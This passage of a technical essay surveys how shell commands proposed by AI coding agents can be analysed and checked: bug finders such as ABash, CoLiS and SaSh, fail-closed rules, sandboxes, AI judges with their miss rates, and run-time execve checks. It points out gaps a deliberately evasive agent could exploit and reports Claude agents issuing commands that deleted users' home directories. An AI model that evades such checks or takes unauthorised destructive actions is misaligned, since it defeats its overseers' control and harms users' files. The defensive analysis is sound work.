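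| Feature | Uses | Files | What an analysis needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | 56,643 | 27,122 | both branches |
| `case` | 6,227 | 5,296 | every branch |
| `.` (sourcing) | 4,922 | 2,900 | the other file |
| `while` | 4,045 | 3,929 | a description that holds for any number of passes |
| `for` | 3,564 | 2,400 | the list of values |
| function definition | 3,455 | 1,500 | the body, at each call |
| `eval` | 42 | 30 | the string |
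| `trap` | 32 | 28 | the stored text |
| `alias` | 2 | 2 | a table of aliases |

Many of these uses are simple. Of the `for` loops, 1,147 have a variable in their list, 213 a command substitution and 126 a wildcard. Jeannerod and colleagues conclude that a program could unroll at least 59% of the loops into copies of their bodies. (The three counts give 58% if no loop is counted twice.) A typical loop deletes old files for each of two Python versions, `2.4` and `2.5`. Only one function in the collection calls itself, so an analysis can nearly always replace a function call with the function's body. At least 1,295 variables are constants that the script sets once, outside any control structure.

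Sourcing is a much bigger obstacle than `eval` because it appears in almost a hundred times as many files. An analysis of these scripts would therefore gain far more from reading the sourced files than from working out the strings passed to `eval`. Even a long list of command specifications would leave gaps, because about 17% of the scripts use at least one command that appears in no more than 200 scripts.

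Debian's scripts may be a poor guide to agents' commands, however. The package manager, dpkg, starts them with arguments that a written policy fixes in advance. More than 80% of their `case` commands test the first argument, so an analysis can try every possible value. An agent's command rarely comes with a list of possible arguments. Tools also generate many of the Debian scripts. The study left out bash scripts, so it has no figures for arrays or `[[ ]]`.

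Agents mostly write short commands for the immediate situation. Li's tests, in which loops and functions mattered little, are better evidence about such commands than the Debian scripts are, though they cover mainly bug-fixing tasks. Neither collection shows what an agent would write to get past a check, since Debian maintainers, for example, have no reason to hide a command in an `eval`.

### Running a script on unknown values

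To accept more scripts, an analysis has to work with values it doesn't know. Abstract interpretation, the method that SEA applies to strings, replaces each value with a description of everything it could be. In this script, the unknown value is the first argument, `$1`:

```
dir=
if [ "$1" = clean ]; then dir=build; fi
echo "directory: $dir"
if [ "$1" = clean ]; then rm -r "$dir"/*; fi
echo finished
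```

After the first line, `dir` is empty. The `if` on the next line may change it, so a simple abstract interpretation merges the two outcomes and records that `dir` is either empty or `build`. It doesn't record which value goes with which argument, so it reports that `rm` may receive the files matching `build/*` or those matching `/*`, which is everything in the root directory. The analysis is sound, but the second case is a false alarm, because the script runs `rm` only when it has also set `dir` to `build`.

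Symbolic execution avoids this mistake by following each path through the script separately. It gives the unknown argument a name, here *a*, and collects the conditions under which bash would take each path:

| First `if` | Second `if` | Conditions | What `rm` does |
|---|---|---|---|
| taken | taken | *a* is `clean` | deletes what matches `build/*` |
| skipped | skipped | *a* is not `clean` | doesn't run |
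| taken | skipped | *a* is `clean` and is not `clean` | impossible path |
| skipped | taken | *a* is not `clean` and is `clean` | impossible path |

A program called a solver checks whether any value satisfies all the conditions on a path. If none does, the analysis discards the path. The difficulty is that the number of paths can double at every `if`, so ten independent tests give 1,024 paths.

Loops are worse, because a loop can have a different path for every number of passes:

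```
count=
while read -r name; do
  if [ "$count" = xxxx ]; then rm "$name"; fi
  count="x$count"
done < names.txt
```

This script adds an `x` to `count` for each line of `names.txt`, and deletes the file named on the fifth line. The number of lines in `names.txt` is unknown. A symbolic execution has to stop after some number of passes through the loop, and if it stops after three, it misses the `rm`. An abstract interpretation can describe `count` as "zero or more copies of `x`". This is true before the loop and stays true after each pass, so it covers files of every length without analyzing more passes. The string `xxxx` fits the description, so the analysis reports that `rm` may run with any single argument.

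The extended fragment already uses a simple form of abstract interpretation in its table of variables and a simple form of symbolic execution in its copying of loop bodies.

### ABash: counting words

In *ABASH* (2007), Mazurak and Zdancewic applied abstract interpretation to bash. Their tool, ABash, describes an unknown value mainly by the number of words it could become: zero, one, or more than one. It can also track whether a user could control the value.

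The command `tar czf $1 dir` packs the directory `dir` into an archive named by `$1`. If `$1` holds `name.tar dir2`, bash splits it into two words, and `tar` packs `dir2` as well. ABash has a description of each program's options, which another script can extract from the manual pages. If an option needs exactly one word and the value might expand to several, ABash warns the user.

An unquoted variable that expands to several words isn't always a mistake. In `mv $FILES "$DIR"`, the programmer probably wants `$FILES` to be a list. ABash therefore relies on a heuristic to decide when splitting is unintended. If a word joins several pieces, as in `$IMAGE/var/tmp`, ABash assumes that it was meant to stay one word. ABash found a bug with this rule in an example script from a tool for managing disk images. The script runs `rm -rf $IMAGE/var/tmp`, and `IMAGE` includes an argument from the user,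 so a space in that argument can make `rm` delete some other directory.

ABash deliberately assumes that a command substitution could print anything, treats a variable that a loop changes in a circular way as completely unknown, and warns about every `eval`. But it ignores wildcards and brace expansion, and it supports only part of the language. Mazurak and Zdancewic do not guarantee that ABash finds every bug or that every warning is right. They expected a tool that tried to prove scripts free of bugs to overwhelm its users with false warnings.

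They tested it on 109 scripts, after excluding those it couldn't handle:

| Scripts | Number | With real word-splitting bugs | With false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| from two public software sites | 49 | 20 | 11 |
| start-up scripts from Ubuntu Linux | 60 | 0 | 11 |

The whole test took less than five seconds on a laptop of the time. The table leaves out one kind of warning, which ABash gives when an unknown argument might turn out to be an option. That warning appeared for 39 of the 49 public scripts and 31 of the Ubuntu scripts, or 64% of the total. Most of these cases weren't exploitable bugs, but the arguments could still be read as options, because the scripts rarely put `--` before them. A sound classifier would therefore have to send most of these scripts to review, unless its policy permitted every option of the programs concerned.

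### CoLiS: following changes to files

CoLiS is a project to check Debian's installation scripts by symbolic execution. ABash examines the words that a program receives, while CoLiS also models what the program does to the file system. Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues (2020), in *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*, describe how it works:

1. Morbig parses the script, and a translator rewrites it in a small language, also called CoLiS, in which every splitting of words is explicit.
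2. The analysis starts from an unknown file system, which it describes with constraints such as "`/etc` contains a directory called `rancid`".
3. For each command and combination of options, a hand-written specification lists the ways it can succeed or fail, and how each changes the constraints.
4. For each way the script can end, the analysis produces a description of how the files before and after are related.

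For example, the script for the package rancid-cgi tries to remove `/etc/rancid/apache.conf`. CoLiS found that the script fails if that path is a directory, because its `rm` command can't remove directories. The method can also check whether running a script twice has the same effect as running it once, as Debian's policy requires, by comparing the descriptions of one run and two runs.

Parts of CoLiS come with proofs. Automated theorem provers checked that its ordinary interpreter follows the definition of the small language. There is no proof that the translation from shell is correct. Such a proof would have needed a formal definition of shell, which didn't exist when the project began. Greenberg and Blatt provided a formal definition in 2019, partly so that others could prove analyses and translators correct against it.

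The translator rejects 23% of the scripts because they contain wildcards, certain variable expansions or complicated redirections. A classifier should also reject what it can't translate. But CoLiS also limits loop iterations and the depth of function calls, and it doesn't model symbolic links on a path. It assumes that no other process changes files at the same time, which is more reasonable for a package manager than for a machine where an agent is running a build in the background.

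Becker and colleagues chose to look for bugs rather than prove scripts correct. They argue that a real Unix system is too complicated to describe completely, and that package maintainers might not understand a property stated about a mathematical model. A suspected bug, however, can be tested on a real machine and reported. They reported more than 150 violations of Debian's policy, of which more than two-thirds had been fixed by the time of a later paper, *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts*.

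### SaSh: assuming that commands succeed

In their 2025 paper, Lazarek and colleagues, the Brown University group that studied the Steam updater, proposed a more ambitious analysis that would give guarantees about every possible execution of a script. They compared two attempts to fix the updater. One runs `rm` only if the directory is not `/`, and the other, because of a single missing character, runs it only if the directory is `/`. ShellCheck, a popular tool that searches scripts for suspicious patterns, can't tell the good fix from the bad one, but an analysis that tracks the value of the directory variable can distinguish them.

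The proposal needs a specification for every program, and the group suggested that a language model could help write them. The model would read a program's manual page and describe the options in a restricted notation. Another tool would then run the program with many combinations of options and files, record what it does, and turn the results into rules. For `rm -f -r` followed by an existing path, the rule would be that the path no longer exists afterwards and the exit status is 0. A program may behave differently in a situation that the tests didn't cover, so a sound analysis couldn't fully rely on these rules.

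*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek et al., 2026) describes a working system, SaSh, with the narrower aim of finding bugs that occur even when conditions are favourable. SaSh assumes that a command either succeeds or fails as a whole, and it follows the failure only where the script tests for it, for example with `if` or `&&`. Considering every way each command could fail would give a huge number of paths and a warning about nearly every line, because a command like `rm a b c` could fail to delete any subset of the three files.

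The `&&` after `cd` in the Steam updater is such a test. SaSh follows both outcomes, uses the solver to confirm that a failed `cd` can lead to `rm` deleting `/*`, and reports the bug. The full script has 342 lines and 83 branching points between the `cd` and the `rm`, and SaSh takes 4.8 seconds on it.

The three-line script at the start runs `rm *.tmp` after a `cd` and has no such test. Under its rule, SaSh would treat the `cd` as successful and miss the case where the `cd` fails and `rm` deletes files in the wrong directory.

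For each unknown word, SaSh records any fixed text at the start, any fixed text at the end, and the range of how many words it could become. In `rm $1/usr`, the argument ends in `/usr` and may become one or more words. SaSh can therefore warn that if `$1` ends in a space, `rm` receives `/usr` as a separate argument.

To find serious bugs quickly, SaSh first explores a few paths, choosing at each branch the side that contains more destructive commands, such as `rm`. It spends up to a third of its time on this before starting a fuller search. In an installer for Debian systems, a loop around a 20-way `case` comes between the mistake and the deletion. SaSh found this bug within 30 seconds using the preliminary search, but didn't find it in an hour without it.

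SaSh handles the more dynamic parts of the shell like this:

| Feature | What SaSh does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| program without a specification | assumes that it has no effects | everything the program does |
| `eval` and `.` | analyses them only if the argument is completely known | commands in other strings and files |
| `trap` | ignores it | the stored commands |
| loop over an unknown list | follows three passes, by default | anything that first happens on a later pass |
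| function with several possible definitions | treats a call as an unknown program | the commands in the body |
| arithmetic | replaces the result with an unknown number | assignments and commands inside the expression |
| background command (`&`) | runs it in sequence | effects of two commands running at once |

These choices all limit the number of warnings, but a classifier that made them would be sound only if it returned "unknown" in the same places.

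### How well SaSh finds bugs

Lazarek and colleagues collected 61 real programs with 116 documented bugs from forums, bug trackers and well-known accidents. SaSh found 115 of the bugs within a minute per program, and 97 within a second. ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42 of the bugs. The group then rewrote the programs behind those 42 bugs, changing the syntax but not the behavior. ShellCheck found none of the bugs in the new versions, and SaSh found all of them.

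The one bug that SaSh missed is a bug only because of what the user wanted. When someone asks a Debian installer to print a list of packages and names a directory, the installer prints the list and then deletes the directory. Deleting a directory the user named is often correct, so SaSh doesn't warn about it by default.

These results probably overstate how well SaSh works, because the group worked out the eight kinds of bug it looks for by reviewing the same programs. Its results on other people's code are better evidence. SaSh found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes. The group checked each bug by hand, and the projects had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing.

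The paper reports no false positives, but it uses a narrow definition. The group ran SaSh on the repaired version of each program and checked whether it still warned about the repaired bug. It never did. This shows that SaSh can distinguish a bug from its fix, but doesn't give the number of false warnings a user would see on ordinary scripts. The group also ran SaSh on 119 correct scripts from a benchmark suite called Koala, but published only the running times:

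| Time limit | Koala scripts fully analysed |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 77 |
| 1 minute | 110 |
| 15 minutes | 116 |

The other three didn't finish within an hour. An incomplete analysis is still useful for finding bugs, since it may already have found some, but a classifier has to treat it as "unknown".

Six of the 61 buggy programs are commands, one to four lines long, that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, issued as an agent. Two deleted the user's home directory, and in another, a failed `cd` led to `rm -rf *` in the wrong place. SaSh found all eight bugs in these programs and needed at most 0.12 seconds for each, which is fast enough to run before every command. But six known accidents aren't a sample of what agents normally write, so they can't show how often SaSh would warn about a harmless command.

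### Too broad to use, or unsound

Because of the halting problem, an analysis of full bash that always finishes must sometimes include commands that can't run, or leave out commands that can. If it includes too many, the answer becomes "this might do anything", and if it leaves any out, it isn't sound. The systems make this choice differently:

| System | Where it keeps every possibility | Where it drops some | Sound for full bash? |
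|---|---|---|---|
| ABash | loops, output of command substitutions | wildcards, unsupported syntax | no |
| CoLiS | starting contents of the file system | long loops, deep function calls, symbolic links | no |
| 2025 Brown proposal | all executions, with checks during the run as a fallback | none intended | that was the aim |
| SaSh | many unknown values and both sides of explicit tests | most failures, unknown programs, long loops, traps | no |

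In SaSh's own tests, a version without the optimistic assumptions and other improvements found at most 97 of the 116 bugs in a minute. Adding the assumptions and most of the other improvements, but not the preliminary search, raised this to 111. The first version found fewer bugs because it considered more possibilities and ran out of time.

A classifier that needs only argument lists can use an analysis that is in some ways simpler than SaSh's, which has to determine which files exist after each program runs. The classifier's analysis can leave those effects to the policy. Whether a command succeeds matters only where it changes the arguments of a later command, as when `cd` is followed by a wildcard.

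A sound analysis can therefore use some of the bug finders' methods. ABash's word counts and SaSh's fixed prefixes could supply the patterns that the extended fragment uses for unknown arguments. Symbolic execution can rule out impossible combinations of branches, provided the classifier returns "unknown" when it reaches a limit.

But an approximation that works for finding bugs may be too weak to justify approval. Suppose the policy permits deleting files in `logs`, and the agent proposes `rm "logs/$name"`. The command has one argument, which begins with `logs/`, but if `name` is `../notes.txt`, `rm` deletes a file outside `logs`. The analysis needs a more detailed description of `name`, such as the regular types in the Brown proposal. If the analysis can show that `name` contains only hexadecimal digits and that `logs` isn't a link to another directory, the classifier can approve the command.

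It is hard to estimate how many more commands this would cover. The Debian counts suggest that handling constants, literal loops and simple functions would bring in a good deal of stored shell code with little loss of precision. Unknown programs and sourced files would remain obstacles that no analysis of the script's text alone can remove.

### What a bug finder's silence means

A bug finder's standard suits developers, who read the warnings themselves and stop using a tool that gives too many false ones. If the tool misses a bug, they are no worse off than before. But a classifier that relied on the same tool would allow a command to run if the tool missed a bug in it. When SaSh gives no warning, it has found none of eight kinds of bug on the paths it had time to explore, and it assumed that most commands work.

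Deliberate evasion makes this worse. SaSh selects the first paths to analyze by searching the unexpanded text for the names of destructive commands. That works for accidents, because people who write `rm` by mistake don't disguise it. An agent trying to avoid a check could use any feature that SaSh skips. The 116 documented bugs measure how well SaSh finds mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how well it would catch such an agent.

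A classifier doesn't need a complete analysis to refuse a command or send it to review. It could run a sound analysis first, then run a bug finder on the commands that would otherwise be allowed. The bug finder would help most where the policy is permissive. For example, if the policy permits `rm` anywhere in the project, an argument list can look acceptable even though an empty variable or a failed `cd` produced it by accident. A warning would be a reason to ask the user, but the absence of one should never count in favour of approval.

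## What to do with a command outside the fragment

When an analysis returns "unknown", the classifier has no evidence that the command is safe, so it should fail closed, meaning that it does not approve the command. It should do the same when a parser crashes, times out or receives input that is too long for it, because an attacker can cause any of these on purpose.

When a command is outside the fragment, the classifier can refuse it, but it can also ask a person, send the command back for the agent to rewrite in a simpler form, run it in a sandbox, let an AI model judge it, or postpone the decision until each program is about to start.

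### How three products fail closed

According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, instead of treating the command as read-only. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters, which are too long for its analysis to parse. It also treats `npm test &&` as unparseable because nothing follows the operator, so a rule that allows `npm` commands doesn't approve it. These rules are not a security boundary around a program, so Anthropic refers users who need firm limits on file and network access to a sandbox. Users can apply their own logic to the full text of a command by writing a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before each tool call.

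When Codex can't split a script, it treats the script as a single call to bash, and the sandbox and approval settings usually determine whether it runs. This fallback works only if no rule allows `bash -lc` in general. As OpenAI explains, Codex compares each rule with the start of the argument list, so such a rule would approve every script that Codex can't split.

GitHub's draft specification requires the parser to return a value for every input instead of stopping with an error, so text it can't parse may produce an ordinary-looking empty list. If the list is empty, the system must refuse the command unless a rule contains the command's exact full text. The specification also forbids treating any parser output, empty or not, as proof that a command is safe. The system uses a name the parser finds, such as `rm`, only to choose which rules to consult.

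### A deletion with an unknown target

Suppose a user asks an agent working in `/work` to delete an old build. The file `old.txt` is supposed to hold the name of a subdirectory of `build`, and the agent proposes this:

```
rm -r "build/$(cat old.txt)"
```

The policy permits `cat` on any file in `/work`. It also permits deleting anything inside `build`, but not `build` itself, and leaves other deletions undecided. From the text, a classifier can work out that `rm` will receive `-r` and one argument that begins with `build/`. The rest depends on the file:

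| Contents of `old.txt` | What `rm` deletes |
|---|---|
| `v1` | `build/v1`, as intended |
| nothing, or there is no such file | all of `build` |
| `../src` | `src`, the project's source code |

### Asking a person

A prompt guarantees that nothing runs without someone's consent. The user also knows what they want, which no analysis can work out. But if the prompt shows only the text of this command, the user has to open `old.txt` or guess what is in it. A better prompt would point out the unknown part and show its current value.

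Saving an approval for the exact text is also risky, because the same text can produce different arguments later. The approval would still apply next week, when `old.txt` might contain `../src`. GitHub's exception for exact matches has this weakness.

The main drawback of asking the user to approve a command is the attention it takes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

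In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment may exaggerate how careless people are. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the automatic alternative. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were meant to look dangerous. `rm -r "build/$(cat old.txt)"` looks routine, so people might miss its danger even more often.

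Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off, so a classifier that prompts for every command it can't analyse may end up protecting nobody. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

### Refusing, or asking for a simpler command

A refusal guarantees that the command doesn't run, but it can block a lot of harmless work. In Li's main test, ShellPlan failed to approve about a quarter of the steps that only read data. A refusal without a reason also leaves the agent to guess what was wrong. The agent may then try to do the same thing with a Python script, which a bash parser can't read at all.

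If the classifier gives a reason for refusing a command, the agent can use it to rewrite the command. Here the classifier could reply that the target of `rm` depends on the output of `cat`, and that the agent should read the file first and then name the directory. The agent runs `cat old.txt`, sees `v1` and proposes `rm -r build/v1`. Every word is now literal, and the policy permits the deletion. If the file contains `../src`, the agent may propose `rm -r build/../src`, and a classifier that resolves the path will send that command to review.

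This response keeps the guarantee of the sound analysis, because nothing runs until the classifier has every argument list. It also prevents a later change to `old.txt` from affecting what `rm` deletes, because the agent has already written `build/v1` into the command.

Rewriting takes at least one more call to the agent's model, and usually one more command. It works badly when a script has to handle thousands of files or values that keep changing. The agent can also miscopy a name, and it now reads any instructions someone has planted in `old.txt`.

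Current products have parts of this mechanism. A Codex rule that forbids a command can include an alternative, such as `rg` instead of `grep`, and OpenAI says Codex may show it when rejecting the command. When a Claude Code user answers "No" and adds a comment, Claude receives the comment as the reason and continues, but without a comment its turn normally stops.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI model decides instead of the user, also returns a reason with each denial, along with an instruction to look for a safer method and not work around the block. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks a person, or ends the process if it can't. A classifier that sends commands back to be rewritten needs a similar limit, or an agent could keep trying different forms until one passed.

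### Running the command in a sandbox

In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a process can do, such as which files it can change. The limits apply regardless of the command's text, so a parsing mistake can't remove them. They also apply to programs started by other programs, such as a test that `make` runs.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the defaults for Codex on a user's own computer. Commands have no network access and can write only to the workspace, which includes the current directory and temporary directories. Inside the workspace, `.git`, where git keeps the project's history, is read-only. The `.codex` directory is also read-only, so a command in the sandbox can't rewrite any rules for Codex that the project keeps there. Codex needs approval to go beyond these limits.

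A sandbox allows any change within its limits, whether useful or harmful. If `old.txt` contains `../src`, the sandbox lets `rm` delete `src`, because `src` is in the workspace. The user can recover the committed files from `.git`, but not edits made since the last commit. To protect those edits, the system has to take a snapshot before running the command and store it where the command can't reach it.

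Sandboxes also get in the way of ordinary work. Installing a package usually needs the network, and committing a change needs write access to `.git`. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Each exception increases the damage a command could do, and network access increases it most, since a command that can read private files can then send them elsewhere. Codex's sandbox may also fail to start inside a container such as Docker, in which case the container has to provide the isolation.

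### Letting an AI model judge

An AI judge is a model that reads a proposed action in context and allows or blocks it. It can use information that a parser can't, such as the user's request. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, Claude Code's judge considers the contents of the script. But an AI judge gives no guarantee, and each judgement takes extra time and computation.

Both Claude Code and Codex offer AI judges. Claude Code has auto mode, which Anthropic's *permission modes* describes as the default for terminal sessions in recent versions. Codex has Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides whether an action may go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI reports that Auto-review approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, and that sessions using it stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode.

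Claude Code's judge first runs a quick filter that outputs only yes or no and tends to block uncertain cases. If the filter blocks an action, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested this on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude did something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out.

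| | Ordinary actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. There were only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for unauthorised actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

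Anthropic later reported results from other tests. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, the judge blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The judge missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. The tests are too different for these numbers to show a trend.

The evidence is less clear for prompt injection, where text that an agent reads contains hostile instructions. None of 720 attempts by the testing company Trajectory Labs succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against the same models with no permission checks, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. These tests used tools for controlling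 a web browser, not shell commands.

How well a judge can handle the `rm` command depends on its input. Claude Code's judge gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output, which Anthropic leaves out because it may contain hostile instructions. The input therefore lacks the contents of `old.txt` unless the agent wrote the file itself. Codex's reviewer typically gets relevant output and, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, can make read-only checks of its own, though it rarely does. It could read the file, but a hostile instruction there could then influence it directly.

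An agent may also get several chances. If a judge had an independent 7% chance of missing each dangerous attempt, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 20% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 77% of the time. The true figures are probably lower because real attempts resemble one another, but the risk from repeated attempts is why a limit on repeated denials matters.

A judge can also fail to answer. Codex doesn't run the action if it can't build the reviewer's prompt, if the review session fails or times out, or if it can't read the reviewer's reply.

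### Analysing each command just before it runs

A checker can also wait until bash has worked out the missing values. Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues, in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, describe a system that does this, though not for safety. PaSh-JIT (2022) is a version of PaSh that looks for parts of a script to run in parallel while the script is already running. One of their examples contains these lines:

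```
OUT=${OUT:-$TOP/output}
mkdir -p "$OUT"
```

The first line gives `OUT` a default value if it has none. Since both variables can come from the environment, the text alone doesn't determine which directory `mkdir` will create. PaSh-JIT deals with this as follows:

1. Before the script starts, PaSh-JIT replaces each command or pipeline that it might speed up with a call to its own engine. The `mkdir` line becomes `source jit.sh "$region9"`. Assignments and loops stay as they are.
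2. Bash runs the changed script. When it reaches the call, `OUT` already has its value.
3. The engine saves the shell state, including variables, options and the last exit status. It sends this state to a compiler with the original command.
4. The compiler expands the words and tries to produce a faster version.
5. The engine restores the state and runs the faster version, or the original if the compiler failed.

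The engine runs through `source`, so any changes the command makes stay in the current shell. In a loop, PaSh-JIT repeats the last three steps on every pass, at which point the loop variable has a single known value.

A safety checker could use the same method with a policy in place of the compiler, but it would have to stop when its analysis fails. An optimiser can safely run the original command in that case, because the script then does what it would have done anyway.

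The checker also has to expand words without causing side effects. Kallas and colleagues considered keeping a second bash process to do this, but found it would be too slow. They wrote their own expansion routine instead, in fewer than 300 lines of Python. It handles most variables, tildes and quotes. It doesn't run command substitutions or evaluate forms such as `${x=foo}`, which can assign a value during expansion.

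PaSh-JIT's routine would therefore give up on the `rm` example. A checker could solve this by splitting the command:

```
name=$(cat old.txt)
rm -r "build/$name"
```

The checker approves `cat old.txt` and lets bash run the first line. It then checks the second line with the value of `name`, say `v1`. Bash reads the file only once, so a later change to `old.txt` makes no difference.

Pausing a script this often could easily change its behaviour. For example, if a script uses `set -e`, a failure inside the checker could end the script. PaSh-JIT behaved exactly like bash on 406 of 408 applicable tests from the POSIX suite, so such problems seem manageable.

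### Checking each program as it starts

A simpler method is to check only the moment when bash starts a program. On Linux and macOS, a process does this through a system call named `execve`, which takes the program's path and its final argument list. OpenAI has published an experimental version of bash that intercepts this call and asks a separate process what to do. The answer depends on the user's rules for Codex:

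| Matching rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| `allow` | The program runs outside the sandbox. |
| `prompt` | A person decides. If the person approves, the program runs outside the sandbox. |
| `forbidden` | The program doesn't start. The user sees an error, and the script receives exit code 1. |
| none | The program runs inside the sandbox. |

This takes only a small patch to one of bash's source files, according to OpenAI's *codex-shell-escalation*. OpenAI's *feat(core): zsh exec bridge*, a change from February 2026, applies the same method to zsh, but only if someone turns it on.

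Checking a command when bash calls `execve` removes most of the uncertainty about bash. By then, bash has replaced the aliases, looked up the functions, parsed any text passed to `eval` and expanded every word, so there is no second parser that could parse the command differently. The checker also receives the full path, so it can distinguish `/bin/ls` from another program called `ls` that comes earlier in `PATH`.

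In the example, the checker first sees `cat old.txt` and allows it. It then sees `rm` with the arguments `-r` and `build/v1`, and allows that too. If the last argument is `build/../src`, the checker can stop `rm` before it deletes anything. Codex's rules compare only fixed words, so to enforce this policy the checker would also have to work out where a path leads.

### What run-time checks miss

A check at run time can't undo commands that have already run. Suppose a script stops a web server, deletes its cache and starts the server again. If the checker blocks the deletion and the script exits, the server stays down. If the script doesn't exit, bash goes on to run commands that may depend on the deletion, as it does after a failed `cd`. An analysis in advance can reject the whole script before any command runs.

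Builtins and redirections are another gap, because bash carries them out without starting a program. The line `> notes.txt` empties a file, and `execve` plays no part in it. A redirection can also do damage before the check:

```
sort notes.txt > notes.txt
```

When a command uses `>` to send the output of `sort` to `notes.txt`, bash empties the file before it starts `sort`, so the contents are lost even if the checker then blocks `sort`. To prevent this, the checker has to intercept redirections inside bash as well, or rely on a sandbox that controls which files bash can write to.

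The check also doesn't cover what a program does after it starts. A Python script, for example, can delete files without starting another program. Because the patch is in bash, it covers only the programs that this copy of bash starts, not those that `make` starts through another shell. OpenAI's version runs its modified bash in a sandbox, which also limits programs without a matching rule.

### Choosing by the worst case

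The right response depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Anthropic graded harm on a scale from 0, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, such as leaking a company's entire source code. If one in every 1,000 commands is dangerous, a judge that sees 1,000 commands a day and misses 11% of the dangerous ones will let one through about every nine days. That might be acceptable if the harm is near the bottom of the scale and a snapshot can repair it in a minute, but not if the command can publish private data.

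A classifier can therefore deal with an unknown command in four steps:

1. Refuse it if any part that the analysis does understand is forbidden.
2. Work out the worst that the unknown part could do. If only an argument is unknown, this is the worst that the known program could do with any value that fits. If the program or some code text is unknown, it is everything that the sandbox permits.
3. Check whether someone could undo that damage with something the command can't reach, such as a snapshot stored outside the sandbox.
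4. Choose the response from this table.

| Worst case | Example | Response | If that isn't possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy to undo | an unknown build script, on a copy of the project and without network access | run it in the sandbox | treat it as one of the cases below |
| possible to undo, but at a cost | a script that changes settings on a development machine | let an AI judge decide, then check each program as it starts | return it to the agent, then ask a person |
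| impossible to undo | deleting the only copy of a file, or sending data to an outside server | return it to the agent | require approval from both a judge and a person, or refuse |

The sandbox comes first because it doesn't need anyone's attention. The more commands it can handle, the fewer prompts people see, and the more likely they are to read them. Run-time checks are a poor choice for the last row unless every earlier command is harmless, because they can't undo commands that have already run.

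Both a judge and a person should have to approve the command. In Anthropic's experiment, the judge blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the judge allowed, but those testers weren't deciding about their own projects. In real sessions, the judge's most common mistake was about what the user had agreed to, which the user can correct. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The prompt should show the values known by then and explain which effects can't be undone.

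OpenAI follows a similar order for its own staff (OpenAI, 2026). It requires Codex to work in a sandbox and allows network access to expected destinations. Requests to cross the sandbox's boundary go to Auto-review. Codex can also log the user's prompts, the approval decisions and the results, which help investigators find out why a file changed when ordinary system logs record only that it did.

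Inside a sandbox, `rm -r "build/$(cat old.txt)"` could at worst delete nearly everything in `/work`, because `old.txt` could contain a path that leads back to `/work`. If the system has just taken a snapshot, it can run the command and restore the files if something goes wrong. If there is no snapshot and `/work` contains uncommitted edits, the classifier should return the command to the agent. The agent can then read `old.txt` and propose `rm -r build/v1`, which the classifier can allow without asking anyone.
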